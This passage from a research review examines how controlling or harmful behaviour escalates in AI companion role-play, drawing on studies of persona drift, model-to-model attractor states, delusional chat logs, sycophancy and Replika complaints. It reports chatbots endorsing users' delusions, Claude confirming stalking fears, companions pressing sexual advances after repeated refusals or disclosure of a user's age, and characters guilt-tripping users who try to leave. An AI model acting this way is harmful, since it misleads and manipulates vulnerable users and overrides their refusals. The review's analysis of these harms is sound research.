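A model can also stop following the description of its character. Early evidence came from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), in which two copies of the same chatbot talked to each other under different instructions, such as answering only in French or being joyful. After each round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question and used a short program to score whether the reply still followed the chatbot's instructions.

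Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B, a large open model of the time, followed its instructions much less closely within eight rounds. It also began to follow the instructions given to its conversation partner, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

The researchers proposed that *attention*, the process by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces a new one, might explain the drift. In a smaller Llama model, the share of attention going to the instructions stayed almost level within each reply but fell sharply from one round to the next. They observed this decline alongside the drift but did not show that one caused the other. That model could read only 4,096 tokens, far fewer than current models accept, so the eight-round figure is now mainly of historical interest, but drift has persisted in later models. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026)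 cites later work in which models gradually lost track of users' constraints and returned to their default ways of responding. It also suggests that a tendency to please the user may pull models away from characters who behave in socially unacceptable ways.

On this evidence, a long scene could make Stefan less jealous. As the model follows his description less closely, he might slip back toward the agreeable assistant or start to sound like Ruth. Some users would see that as a fault, much as Character.AI users complained that their characters had become too tame.

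Escalation would then need another source, which could be Stefan's earlier demands acting as few-shot examples. If those demands have become steadily more controlling, the character could become harsher than anything in his original description. No experiment has yet separated the effect of such demands in a role-play from the effect of the description losing its influence.

### Where models settle when they talk to each other

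When two models talk to each other, neither has a person's reasons to stop, and some of these conversations reach a similar state whatever the topic. Researchers call such an end state an *attractor*, a term from physics and mathematics for a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Some models debated copies of themselves and others debated different models. Overall, the debates became friendlier. On a scale from −1 (rejecting the other side's last point) to 1 (endorsing it), average agreement rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last ones.

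In one debate about school uniforms, Gemini Flash Lite thanked GPT-4o mini for a thoughtful point, and GPT-4o mini thanked Gemini for its openness. Each reply returned the praise and usually added a little more. By the later turns, the two were trading near-identical compliments about each other's dedication and had almost stopped discussing uniforms. Neither model had demanded anything, so reciprocity drove this small feedback loop.

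Not every model behaved this way. When models talked to copies of themselves, their flattery started at similar levels and then diverged:

| Model | Flattery, early turns | Flattery, late turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Nemotron | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The scale runs from 0 to 1, and another language model assigned the scores. Claude Haiku's decline coincided with a habit of commenting on the conversation itself. Late in one exchange about New Year's resolutions, it wrote, "I need to gently interrupt this pattern". Its partners picked up the habit, and on average they flattered slightly less than when they talked to copies of themselves. Haiku also changed less than any other model when paired with a different model.

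Such an interruption can fail, however. In a debate about phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two sides had tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite responded with another compliment, calling the question a "critical metacognitive insight". Similarly, if a user steps out of a scene to question it, an agreeable character could praise their honesty and carry on as before.

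A conversation can grow friendlier, with more praise, without the models' positions growing more extreme. When Ko and Geiping assigned no sides, each model settled at its own level of support for a proposal and did not keep moving toward an extreme.

These end states also differ between models. For its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had several Claude models each talk to a copy of itself in 200 conversations of 30 turns. About a third of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations ended in what the company calls "spiritual bliss", with long runs of capitalized affirmations and infinity symbols. That ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Opus 4.6 most often ended by trading single emoji, and Mythos Preview by having a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation would not end. Among other developers' models, two copies of GPT-5.2 tend to start building things,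 according to the forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*. In one exchange, they kept refining a "Growth Contract" while asking each other for details to put in it. A loop that researchers find in one companion model may therefore be absent from its successor or take another form.

Anthropic also tested the opposite of an enthusiastic partner, a user who repeatedly sent only the word "hi". Mythos Preview often answered with stories that grew across dozens of turns. In one, a list of number facts became a full Shakespearean play with two cows and a crow that held a grudge. The stories were harmless, so this does not count as escalation, but it shows that a model can build up a story with almost no help from a user who neither agrees to anything nor matches its emotion. The growth also had limits. In one of these conversations, the model staged a grand ceremony at turn 49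 and then wrote shorter, quieter entries.

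## How user and model push each other

In an ordinary scene, the user and the model react to each other, so a rise in one side's intensity can raise the other's, which can in turn affect the first. Whether the rise grows or fades depends on how strongly each side reacts and how quickly its intensity falls on its own. There is little such feedback when a user sends only "hi", because the model has almost nothing to react to.

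### A two-line model of the loop

Let m be the intensity of the model's latest message and u the intensity of the user's. In Ruth's scene, m could stand for how controlling Stefan is and u for how far Ruth gives in to him. One round later, the new values are:

m′ = a·m + b·u

u′ = d·u + c·m

The numbers a and d measure *self-influence*, the effect of a speaker's earlier messages on their own later ones. With a = 0.7, Stefan keeps 70% of his previous intensity even if Ruth has no effect on him. The number b measures how strongly he reacts to her, and c measures how strongly she reacts to him.

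If Ruth's intensity rises by 1, Stefan's rises by b in the next round, and b·c of the original rise then returns to Ruth. This product is the *loop gain*, the amount of a rise in intensity that returns after passing through both parties. Meanwhile, Stefan loses a share 1 − a of his own intensity each round, and Ruth loses 1 − d of hers. As long as a and d are below 1 and none of the four numbers is negative, the loop grows only if:

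b·c > (1 − a)(1 − d)

At the threshold, m and u can both stay constant from one round to the next. The first line then becomes (1 − a)·m = b·u, and the second becomes (1 − d)·u = c·m. Multiplying these and cancelling m and u gives (1 − a)(1 − d) = b·c.

With a = 0.7 and d = 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The table shows Stefan's intensity after he makes one demand of intensity 1, with Ruth starting from 0. He reacts to her equally strongly in both columns (b = 0.4), and only her reaction to him differs.

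| Round | c = 0.2 (loop gain 0.08) | c = 0.4 (loop gain 0.16) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 1.58 |

The first loop dies down, while the second eventually grows by about 5% a round. Even in the growing loop, Stefan is milder after five rounds than at the start, so someone who read only the opening of the chat might conclude the scene was calming down.

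A loop below the threshold can still make a scene more intense. Suppose Stefan's character description adds 0.1 to his intensity every round. His intensity would level off at 0.33 if Ruth did not react to him at all, but at 1.0 with the weaker loop from the table. A scene that escalates for a while and then stays level may therefore also contain a feedback loop.

These numbers are illustrative, not fitted to real chats. Real intensity has a ceiling, and Ruth's reactions may change as she gets tired or annoyed. The model still separates two of the explanations for escalation. If a is above 1, Stefan escalates with no help from Ruth. If a is below 1 and nothing outside the conversation pushes him, he keeps escalating only if her reactions push him.

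### Four pathways in delusional chats

*The Dynamics of Delusion* comes closest to estimating these four numbers, though it studies a different kind of conversation. It covers 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had delusional episodes while using them. The participants were found through media contacts and a support group for people who feel that AI chatbots harmed them. Ten mainly used GPT-4o. Many came to believe that the chatbot was sentient, or that they had discovered a theory mixing pseudoscience with mysticism.

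A language model labeled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, using the three messages before it as context. It labeled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsements. The researchers used these labels to estimate four pathways of influence, which match the four numbers in the two-line model: chatbot to itself (a), user to chatbot (b), chatbot to user (c) and user to themselves (d).

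Each pathway has a running total of influence, z, which changes with every message:

new z = e^(−λ) · (old z + x)

Here x is 1 if the latest message from the influencing speaker endorsed a delusion and 0 if it did not. The number λ sets how fast the influence fades. The total goes back to zero when a new conversation starts. Two of the totals then set the chance that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion:

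log odds = baseline + β(user to chatbot) · z(user to chatbot) + β(chatbot to itself) · z(chatbot to itself)

Each β is the strength of a pathway before any fading. A matching equation covers the user's messages. The first two columns of figures below are the study's average estimates, and the last two are calculated from those averages with the equation.

| Pathway | Strength (log odds) | Half-life (messages) | Effect on the next message | Summed effect on all later messages |
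|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 2.57 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.24 | 2.54 | 0.95 | 4.0 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.0 |

The half-life is the number of messages, counted on the side of the speaker being influenced, after which half the effect is gone.

The user's influence on the chatbot starts out by far the strongest. Its value of 2.57 in log odds would multiply the odds of a delusional reply by 13, but only 23% of it survives each step. The chatbot's influence on itself starts at half that strength, and 76% of it survives each step. Over all later messages, one delusional message from the chatbot adds about five times as much to the chatbot's own log odds as one from the user does. The chatbots also sent twice as many delusional messages as the users. When the researchers totaled the influence over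 the real conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest.

Suppose a chatbot has endorsed a delusion in every message for some time, while the user has said nothing delusional. Using the average estimates, its next message has about an 81% chance of endorsing the delusion again, compared with 7% when there is no delusional history. If the chatbot then sends three messages without the delusion, the chance drops to about 31%. The chatbot can therefore keep endorsing a delusion after the user has stopped expressing it, but this tendency fades quickly once interrupted.

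The researchers also tested whether the influence runs both ways. They compared the full model with a version in which users affected chatbots and each side affected itself, but chatbots had no effect on users. The full model fitted the data better, by more than chance could plausibly explain. With almost 400,000 messages, however, even a weak influence would be detectable, and the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, improved by only about 1%. The result is good evidence that the chatbots had some effect on these users, but the test does not measure how large it was.

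*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a chatbot can sway users with their own ideas even if they are not gullible. The paper simulates an ideally rational user talking to a chatbot with a bias toward validating the user's claims, a tendency called *sycophancy*. Even this user could become highly confident in a false belief. The problem remained when the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. It also remained when the chatbot could not make false claims, because the chatbot could still choose true statements that suited the user's theory.

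### How reliable the delusion estimates are

All 19 participants had severe episodes. The researchers would probably never have seen a conversation in which the chatbot endorsed a strange idea and the user dismissed it. The chatbots could therefore influence typical users much less.

The small number of people also leaves the average strength of the user's push very uncertain. The paper describes all four pathways as significant, but the 95% confidence interval for this one runs from −3.16 to 8.31, which includes zero. The push was clearly brief, but the evidence that it was strong on average is weak. Its strength also varied enormously between people. If that variation follows the bell curve that the statistical model assumes, delusional messages from about a quarter of users would make the chatbot less likely to endorse a delusion.

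Labeling errors are a further problem. Human raters disagreed with a quarter of the delusion labels on chatbot messages and a third of those on user messages, and agreed only moderately with one another. Random errors would make every pathway look weaker than it is. But the labeling model also read three earlier messages when it labeled each one, so it might have labeled a neutral message delusional because of the messages before it. Such errors would look like influence lasting several messages, which is what the study reports for self-influence.

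The estimates also rest on *Granger causality*, a limited idea of cause. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if it helps predict the other's future better than the other's own past does alone. This can mislead when something else drives both. If a user returns to the same theory every night, for example, the topic would make both sides' messages delusional for hours, and the analysis could wrongly attribute that effect to the chatbot's earlier messages. The researchers acknowledge that hidden causes could distort their results. An experiment would settle the matter, but it would require provoking delusions in people.

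Experiments on ordinary tasks carry no such risk, and they confirm that self-influence exists. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* describes reasoning errors, invented facts and stylistic quirks spreading from one model reply to the next. When Li and colleagues blanked out a model's earlier replies, its final answers improved slightly on average. They tested whether the shorter conversation explained this by comparing two placeholders on a smaller set of conversations. A short placeholder raised scores by 0.069 and one as long as the original reply raised them by 0.068, so the gain came from removing what the model had written. These average effects are much smaller than the self-influence in the delusion study, perhaps because coding and math problems have correct answers.

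### Sycophancy between people and models

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for feedback in much more ordinary conversations. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models side by side without knowing which was which. The topics included personal values, controversial issues and emotional wellbeing. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's profile.

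Another language model scored every turn from 1 to 10 on two traits. One was sycophancy, which in a user's message meant excessive praise, unwarranted agreement or fishing for approval. The other was relationship-seeking, which meant treating the other party as a friend and building an emotional connection. For conversations with at least three user turns, the researchers predicted each side's score from the other side's previous score, controlling for that side's own previous score. The resulting coefficients correspond to b and c in the two-line model.

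In the human conversations, each side became slightly more sycophantic after the other did. When a user's score was one point higher, the model's next score was 0.15 points higher. The model's effect on the user was smaller, at 0.06 points. Relationship-seeking also rose on both sides.

With simulated users, one of these effects reversed. The simulated user still became more sycophantic after the model did, but the model became less sycophantic after the simulated user became more so. The model also became less relationship-seeking after the simulated user became more so, while the simulated user responded little to the model's relationship-seeking. The simulated user's previous relationship-seeking score strongly predicted its next one.

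One likely reason is that the simulated users behaved differently from the start. About 90% of the real users' sycophancy scores were the lowest possible, and the average was 1.18. The simulated users averaged 3.41 and grew more sycophantic as the conversation went on. Real users also wrote in short, informal fragments while GPT-4o wrote polished paragraphs, and a model may react differently to a polished compliment than to "ok thanks".

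This is a serious problem for research on role-play, where researchers have good reasons to use simulated users: they cost less, and nobody gets hurt. A test in which GPT-4o played Ruth could show Stefan backing off when a real Ruth would have encouraged him. The drift experiments in *The Assistant Axis* also relied on simulated users, although they used other models and measured something else. GPT-4o with a written profile is a fairly basic simulator, and Kirk and colleagues point to newer ones that learn from real users' behavior.

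### A simulated spiral of paranoia

An earlier simulation, reported in *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), produced a loop in which the user and chatbot influenced each other. The paper is named after a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot. The user opened by saying that colleagues had left them out of a team lunch, perhaps on purpose. The chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

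In 300 ten-turn conversations, paranoia in a message from either the user or the model predicted more paranoia in the other's next message. The table lists the coefficients alongside those from the human and simulated conversations in PRISM-X.

| Study and trait | Who played the user | Effect of user on model (b) | Effect of model on user (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, sycophancy | People | 0.151 | 0.057 |
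| Same | GPT-4o | −0.084 | 0.057 |
| Same, relationship-seeking | People | 0.139 | 0.074 |
| Same | GPT-4o | −0.084 | −0.016 |
| Dohnány and colleagues, paranoia | GPT-4o-mini | 0.450 | 0.374 |

The last figure for relationship-seeking under GPT-4o, −0.016, is too close to zero to count as an effect.

In the two-line model, these numbers give a loop gain of 0.151 × 0.057, or about 0.009, for sycophancy between people and models. If both sides carried over the same share of their own intensity, that share would have to exceed 91% for the loop to grow. In the paranoia simulation, the loop gain is about 0.17, and the share would only have to exceed 59%. Two sides can therefore reinforce each other without runaway growth. This is probably what happened in the human conversations, where users' sycophancy rose only gently over a handful of turns. These comparisons are loose because the studies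 used different traits and scales, and the conversations were too short to show what happens by turn 40.

The design of the paranoia simulation may also explain much of its stronger loop. The researchers told the simulated user to be paranoid, and in some runs they told the chatbot to encourage it. The same model wrote both parts and graded them, so the scores may reflect how that model portrays a paranoid conversation. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can reveal little about how people think. Their experiment does show that GPT-4o-mini readily adapts to paranoia in the messages it receives.

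It also shows that simulated users don't always reverse the loop. When GPT-4o played an ordinary participant, a rise in its sycophancy predicted less sycophancy in the model's next turn, although the models were more sycophantic overall than they were with people. When GPT-4o-mini played a paranoid employee, a rise in its paranoia predicted more paranoia in the chatbot's next message. A simulated Ruth's instructions could therefore determine the result of a role-play test, so whoever builds her needs to check her against real users first.

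### Does the chatbot follow itself or the user?

The delusion study found that the chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest accumulated influence on what it wrote. Yet in *The Assistant Axis*, the user's latest message was a good predictor of how far the model was from its usual assistant persona. If both findings hold for Stefan, it is unclear whether he is following Ruth or his own earlier messages.

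Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the two studies measured the user. The delusion study gave each message a yes-or-no label for whether it endorsed a delusion. If a user writes, "Draft the next chapter of the prophecy," a labeler could reasonably answer no, because the user has made a request without stating a belief. If the chatbot then writes another delusional chapter, the analysis will tend to attribute it to the chatbot's own earlier chapters, even though the user asked for it. *The Assistant Axis* used a numerical summary of the whole message's meaning, so a request like this would count as influence from the user.

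*The Assistant Axis* has the opposite weakness. Users write in response to the model's earlier replies, so a prediction based on Ruth's question alone attributes some of Stefan's influence to her. Each study therefore probably overstates the influence of the side it found more important.

The two studies also measured different outcomes over different lengths of time. One tracked a persona through simulated chats of up to 15 turns, and the other tracked a belief through real chats that averaged about 20,000 messages per person. These outcomes can differ, since a chatbot can return to the tone of a helpful assistant and still agree with a user's false claim to have overturned modern physics.

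The two findings could then describe different parts of the same reply. The user's latest message may largely determine what kind of reply comes next, while the earlier conversation determines much of its content. Ruth's question in turn 7 calls for an answer from a boyfriend, whatever Stefan has said before. Whether he answers "Of course, have fun" or tells her to stay home may depend more on the three demands he has already made. If so, Ruth could change the subject and get a pleasant answer about risotto, but Stefan would still enforce his old rules when she mentioned her friends again.

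This is a guess, but researchers could test it by keeping Ruth's question fixed and replacing Stefan's earlier demands with mild remarks, then keeping his demands and replacing her question. Li and colleagues have done the first half of this experiment for practical tasks. For role-play, neither study can replace the experiment, because neither varied the two sides separately.

### How far the findings reach into role-play

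The delusion study deliberately excluded fiction by instructing its labeling model to count only apparently sincere belief and to ignore storytelling, jokes and hypotheticals. Its estimates therefore describe people who seemed to mean what they wrote, and a user who knows that a character is made up may be much harder to influence.

But that protection can wear off. According to *The Dynamics of Delusion*, some of the delusional conversations seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and turned into belief over time. The labels would have missed the early part of such a conversation, when the story was growing but nobody believed it yet.

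Control also differs from delusion and sycophancy. In all three studies, both sides moved up the same scale. Two paranoid speakers both become more paranoid, and two flatterers both flatter more. But when Stefan becomes more controlling, Ruth gives in more instead of becoming more controlling herself. Researchers who scored both of them for control would see his score rise while hers stayed at zero, and might conclude that there was no loop. To detect one, they would need to score his demands and her compliance separately.

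Sycophancy is also a poor substitute for control because a sycophantic model might tighten the rules if Ruth seems to enjoy them or drop them as soon as she objects. Relationship-seeking is closer to what a companion character does. The mutual effect of about 0.1 points in human chats makes a slow rise in affection plausible, but it gives no reason to expect the character to give orders.

*Illusions of Intimacy* drew on more than 30,000 screenshots of companion chats that users of Replika, Character.AI and similar apps posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A content filter scored each message for sexual content, violence, harassment and self-harm. In every category, the score of the chatbot's reply rose with the score of the user's message. The chatbots played along with about 60% to 70% of users' strongly sexual or violent messages, and refused or deflected fewer than 10%.

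This supports the b term in the two-line model, the effect of the user on the chatbot. The researchers also conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges, but their counts are less clear. They recorded the turn in which each side first sent strongly sexual content. Users led by 674 cases to 383 in the first turn of a screenshot, but chatbots led by 879 to 594 over the next three, so the four-turn totals are almost equal. The later chatbot messages could be replies in kind, or the chatbots could have escalated by themselves. The screenshots typically contain only five turns and often start in the middle of a chat, so the earlier messages are missing. People also tend to post the most shocking parts of their chats.

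Characters sometimes escalated with little encouragement from users. Kieserman and colleagues describe Character.AI users who were surprised by how easily characters steered a chat toward sex. One user guessed that the characters had learned from fan fiction in which consent is doubtful.

There is less evidence for influence in the opposite direction, from character to user. For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 adults who use role-play companions. One had gone to a character to vent but had picked a harsh one, and its hostile replies became increasingly harsh and "toxic", which "fueled" the user's anger. The user kept thinking about the character afterwards and said this made them more likely to respond bluntly to people who crossed a line. This is the clearest account of a two-way loop in role-play among these studies, but it relies on one person's memory. It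 also shows reciprocity rather than compliance, since the user was fighting back.

Another participant often started sexual conversations with a character and said he had to be "very careful" not to take them further, because the system would give him anything. In the two-line model, only his self-control keeps d and c low. A third said that companions sometimes became sexual against the participant's wishes.

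Deng and colleagues also observed 102 people using role-play characters on a purpose-built platform for a week. GPT-4.1 played the characters, which were copies of popular ones from Character.AI. The researchers checked the results of an automatic filter and found no problem in 83% of the 17,305 exchanges. Almost all the rest involved violence or harassment, and only 23 exchanges were sexual. Participants knew that researchers were recording them, which may explain some of that restraint.

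The group with the fewest signs of depression, loneliness and anxiety had the largest share of flagged exchanges, at 24%, compared with 6% to 11% in the other groups. This may be because they were playing out fights and adventures for fun, which a filter could score as violence. If so, counting intense messages is a poor way to find harmful loops. It is more useful to measure how a user's response to one message changes the model's next one, and whether the user wanted that change.

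## What happens when users obey and when they refuse

Most evidence on users who obey comes from one company's chat logs, while most evidence on users who refuse comes from complaints, screenshots and interviews. The two groups therefore also differ in which product they used, when they used it and what they wanted from it.

### Users who treat the AI as a master

*Authority projection* means a user treats the AI as a superior whose judgment or permission counts for more than the user's own. Ruth does something like this in turn 7, when she asks Stefan whether she can go out. To find out how often this happens, Sharma and colleagues analyzed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

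To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant ones, such as coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for authority projection and six other traits, using a four-level scale from "none" to "severe", and described the relevant behavior. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating, though on a four-level scale that still allows a good deal of error.

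The study classed telling Claude "you're the expert on this" as mild authority projection, "you know better than me" as moderate, and "I submit to your wisdom completely" as severe. According to Anthropic's summary, severe cases occurred in about 1 in 3,900 conversations, or roughly 385 in the whole sample. Mild cases occurred in about 1 in 175 conversations. Moderate cases occurred in about 1 in 8,500, which made them less than half as common as severe ones.

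The shortage of moderate cases suggests that many of these users set up the hierarchy at the start. If most had slid gradually from respect into submission, many conversations should have ended at the moderate level. A user who opens by calling Claude "Master" would probably get a severe rating straight away. This is weak evidence, because each conversation received one overall rating, which does not show the order of events.

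The researchers sorted 539 of these conversations by the role the user gave Claude. The most common role was an expert or mentor, with a title such as "Sensei". Relationships between an owner and their property were also fairly common. In one group, users called Claude "Master" and themselves "servant", "dog" or "possession". They asked permission with phrases like "may this subordinate ask" and deferred to Claude on money and relationships. In another group, users asked Claude to "command", "discipline" or "punish" them. Some kept this up for more than 100 exchanges.

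Part of this was role-play, since the summary of the "Master" group mentions creative role-play and pet-play (in which a person acts as someone's animal) alongside life guidance and technical help. The counts do not separate a user who plays a servant in a story from one who lets Claude run their finances. The study's findings on emotional attachment show how hard it would be to guess which users were role-playing. One group of strongly attached users had written relationship rules and "memory files" that made Claude their romantic partner, and more than half said the relationship was real and not role-play.

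The second most common pattern among the 539 conversations reversed the hierarchy, with the user as master and Claude as servant. Opus was supposed to flag only users who submitted to the AI, so it flagged these cases by mistake and probably missed many others like them.

Many of the submissive users also differ from Ruth in that they asked Claude to start giving orders, whereas she gave in to a demand Stefan had made. The descriptions of authority projection contain little about Claude's replies, so it is unclear whether Claude's orders became more demanding as users obeyed.

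### Beliefs escalated, but decisions mostly did not

Sharma and colleagues did examine how conversations developed in three other areas. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. They call this the potential for *distortion*. Opus read the summary of each group of conversations and coded whether that potential grew or stayed the same.

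| What the AI could distort | Conversations rated moderate or severe | What users typically did | Most common course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 7,200 | Sought validation and built on it | Escalating |
| Value judgments | 7,883 | Asked for moral verdicts and accepted them | Stable |
| Actions | 13,172 | Asked for instructions and followed them | Stable, though a substantial number escalated |

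The conversations about beliefs look most like a feedback loop. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that someone was watching or stalking them. Claude treated ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof, replying with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users took each confirmation as further evidence. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, their suspicions grew into beliefs about conspiracies involving relatives, colleagues and intelligence agencies.

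These conversations show that one side's claims can grow while the other side agrees. However, the roles are the reverse of those in Ruth's scene, because here the user makes the claims and Claude goes along with them.

Users came closer to obeying in conversations about actions. In one group, Claude wrote users' romantic messages word for word, emojis included, and gave instructions such as waiting three to four hours before sending. Users accepted the messages with few or no changes and kept coming back for the next one, for 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Most conversations about actions stayed level, though conversations like these should have escalated the most if obedience were enough to drive escalation.

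One possible reason is that following an instruction often settles the matter. A user who has sent the message returns with a new question, which may be no bigger than the last. An accepted belief can instead become the basis for a larger one, and so can an accepted rule. Once Ruth has agreed to text Stefan whenever she goes out, asking her to check with him before accepting invitations is only a small extension. Controlling role-play might therefore escalate where requests for advice do not, but the study did not test this.

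The codes are also a rough measure of escalation. The codes for beliefs, for example, are based on 132 summaries covering all 7,200 conversations, and the researchers noticed during development that summaries were not always accurate. A conversation also counted as escalating if it added more and more false beliefs, even if Claude's replies were equally enthusiastic throughout. In that case, the user's theory would have grown without any change in the model's behavior.

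Anthropic writes that users project authority and accept answers without question "in ways that create a feedback loop with Claude". But it attributes the problem to users voluntarily giving up authority and Claude going along with it, not to Claude pushing them in a particular direction. Users also tended to approve of these chats at the time. The logs are therefore evidence of a loop that users drive and Claude accommodates. They are much weaker evidence that a character demands more because the user obeyed, since few users pushed back and there are few cases to compare with those who obeyed.

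Obedience can have consequences outside the chat. In about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had written or coached, and many regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted against their values were more common when authority projection was higher. This is a correlation, and the researchers probably missed many cases, since they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation.

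### Users who said no to Replika

The largest collections of refusals concern Replika, and they are old. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 35,390 conversation excerpts and posts from March 2017 to March 2023 by 10,149 users of a Reddit forum about the app. Two researchers developed categories by labeling 2,000 items, and GPT-4o labeled the rest.

This process identified harmful behavior by Replika in 29% of the collection. Harassment and violence made up 34% of the harmful cases, with sexual misconduct alone accounting for 16%. Control, the category closest to Stefan's behavior, made up 6%, or 639 cases, which is just under 2% of everything collected. In one of them, a user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes, on the grounds that the user wanted to spend more time with it. So even control can begin with the user handing over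 a decision.

The researchers counted an advance as sexual misconduct only if the user expressed discomfort, refused or asked Replika to stop. Cases involving minors or the endorsement of unethical practices counted regardless. In one example, Replika grabs the user by the hair and kisses them. The user shouts at it to stop, Replika asks whether it should, and the user shouts again. The same advance would not have counted if the user had kissed back, so the category contains many refusals but almost no compliance to compare them with. The size of the category also does not show how often Replika stopped when asked.

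*AI-induced sexual harassment* examines what happened after users objected, drawing on 800 complaints from Google Play reviews posted between September 2017 and October 2023. In 177 of them (22.1%), users described persistent misbehavior, often after they had clearly said no. One wrote that Replika attempted to have sex "after I said no several times". Another 85 (10.6%) described safety measures that failed, such as a "brother" setting that did not prevent flirting. Only 23 complaints (2.9%) were specifically about role-play, although 317 were too vague for the researchers to identify any context.

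These complaints show that refusal sometimes failed, including when users repeated it. The percentages are shares of complaints, so 22.1% is not the rate at which refusal failed.

Other complaints in the same study point to causes that have little to do with a feedback loop. In 79 cases, users said that Replika became sexual unusually early. It offered one user blurred lingerie pictures in the seventh message, saying it "missed" the user, which left little time for the user's compliance to build up. In 93 cases, users described romantic or sexual approaches that led to an offer of a paid subscription. Such offers could recur whatever the user wrote.

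The timing of the complaints also suggests that product decisions mattered. Complaints peaked at just under 3% of a month's reviews around December 2022, when the company introduced erotic selfies for male avatars, and fell sharply after it restricted sexual features in early 2023. The timing is not conclusive, because news coverage may have influenced what people complained about. Still, a change that affects many users at once is hard to explain by how each user had been replying.

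Replika's models in those years were also far weaker than today's. According to the study's timeline, the app used GPT-2 from March 2020, gained access to GPT-3 that June, and by August 2021 was running its own version of GPT-2. In some cases, it may have failed to stop because it didn't understand what the user wanted. A current model that carried on after a clear "no" would need a different explanation, such as a character description that calls for persistence.

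### More recent refusals

Two studies from September 2026 cover more recent products. Chen and Hiniker's participants had used a mix of companion apps and general assistants. The woman whose companion objected to her dress also told him to stop when he turned an ordinary dinner scene sexual. He apologized several times, then started again.

If the user's latest message has a strong but brief effect, as *The Dynamics of Delusion* estimated in delusional chats, that could explain why a companion apologizes and then resumes its advances. After the apology, the user's "stop" was one line in a context that probably still contained the companion's earlier advances and any description that encouraged them.

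Another participant's account allows a rough comparison of complying with and refusing the same companion. The companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved it, and did not accept her answer when she swore that she did. She also told it that she disliked how it turned every topic sexual. They argued, but it continued, saying that their relationship had already reached that stage and that sexuality was part of its nature.

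This fits the explanation that a character behaves much the same whatever the user does. But it is a weak test, because she gave in to one demand and refused a different one. Her account also describes persistence more than escalation, because the companion kept asking for the same reassurance rather than for something larger.

The same woman described a role-play in which she was a student and he was her professor. While she tried to follow the lecture, he fixated on the male student next to her and accused her of being unfaithful. She had to explain herself repeatedly. Nothing in her account suggests she encouraged the jealousy, so the stock plot of the possessive lover may have been enough to produce it.

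When a third participant argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more. An app designed this way can earn money from arguments even if the model has learned nothing from the user's replies.

The other September study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, draws on 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed relevant to teenagers. One user told a chatbot to stop, and it replied that it would continue. Another told a character during role-play that they were underage, but the sexual language went on. Others found it hard to leave. One user's character acted upset whenever the user said they would be away for a while. Another user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as if it would hurt the chatbot, despite knowing the chatbot was not real.

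Some users got around the problem by editing the character's messages. Rewriting an unwanted advance removes the original from the model's context, whereas writing "stop" leaves it there and adds an objection. To the extent that a model's earlier lines act as examples for its later ones, editing should work better than objecting. Like regenerating a reply, editing also leaves a misleading log.

The study cannot show how common any of these experiences are among teenagers. GPT-4o-mini inferred from the text whether a teenager had probably written each post. It also selected the quotations, and was told to prioritize dependence, distress and difficulty stopping. To protect the writers, the researchers paraphrased the quotations they published, so the exact wording of any refusal is lost.

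### Chatbots that gave way

Some chatbots do accept a user's decision to leave. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her Replika companion that she wanted to go out and talk to people instead. It agreed that this might be good for her, but added that she would always have it. Another participant's companion told him to enjoy his day when he left for school, and asked to hear about it that evening. Both chatbots invited the user back, but neither tried to stop them from leaving.

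In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) looked more closely at how control passes between user and chatbot. They built Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and spoke like a casual friend. 22 adults chatted with Day over about a month, then went through their messages with a researcher in interviews.

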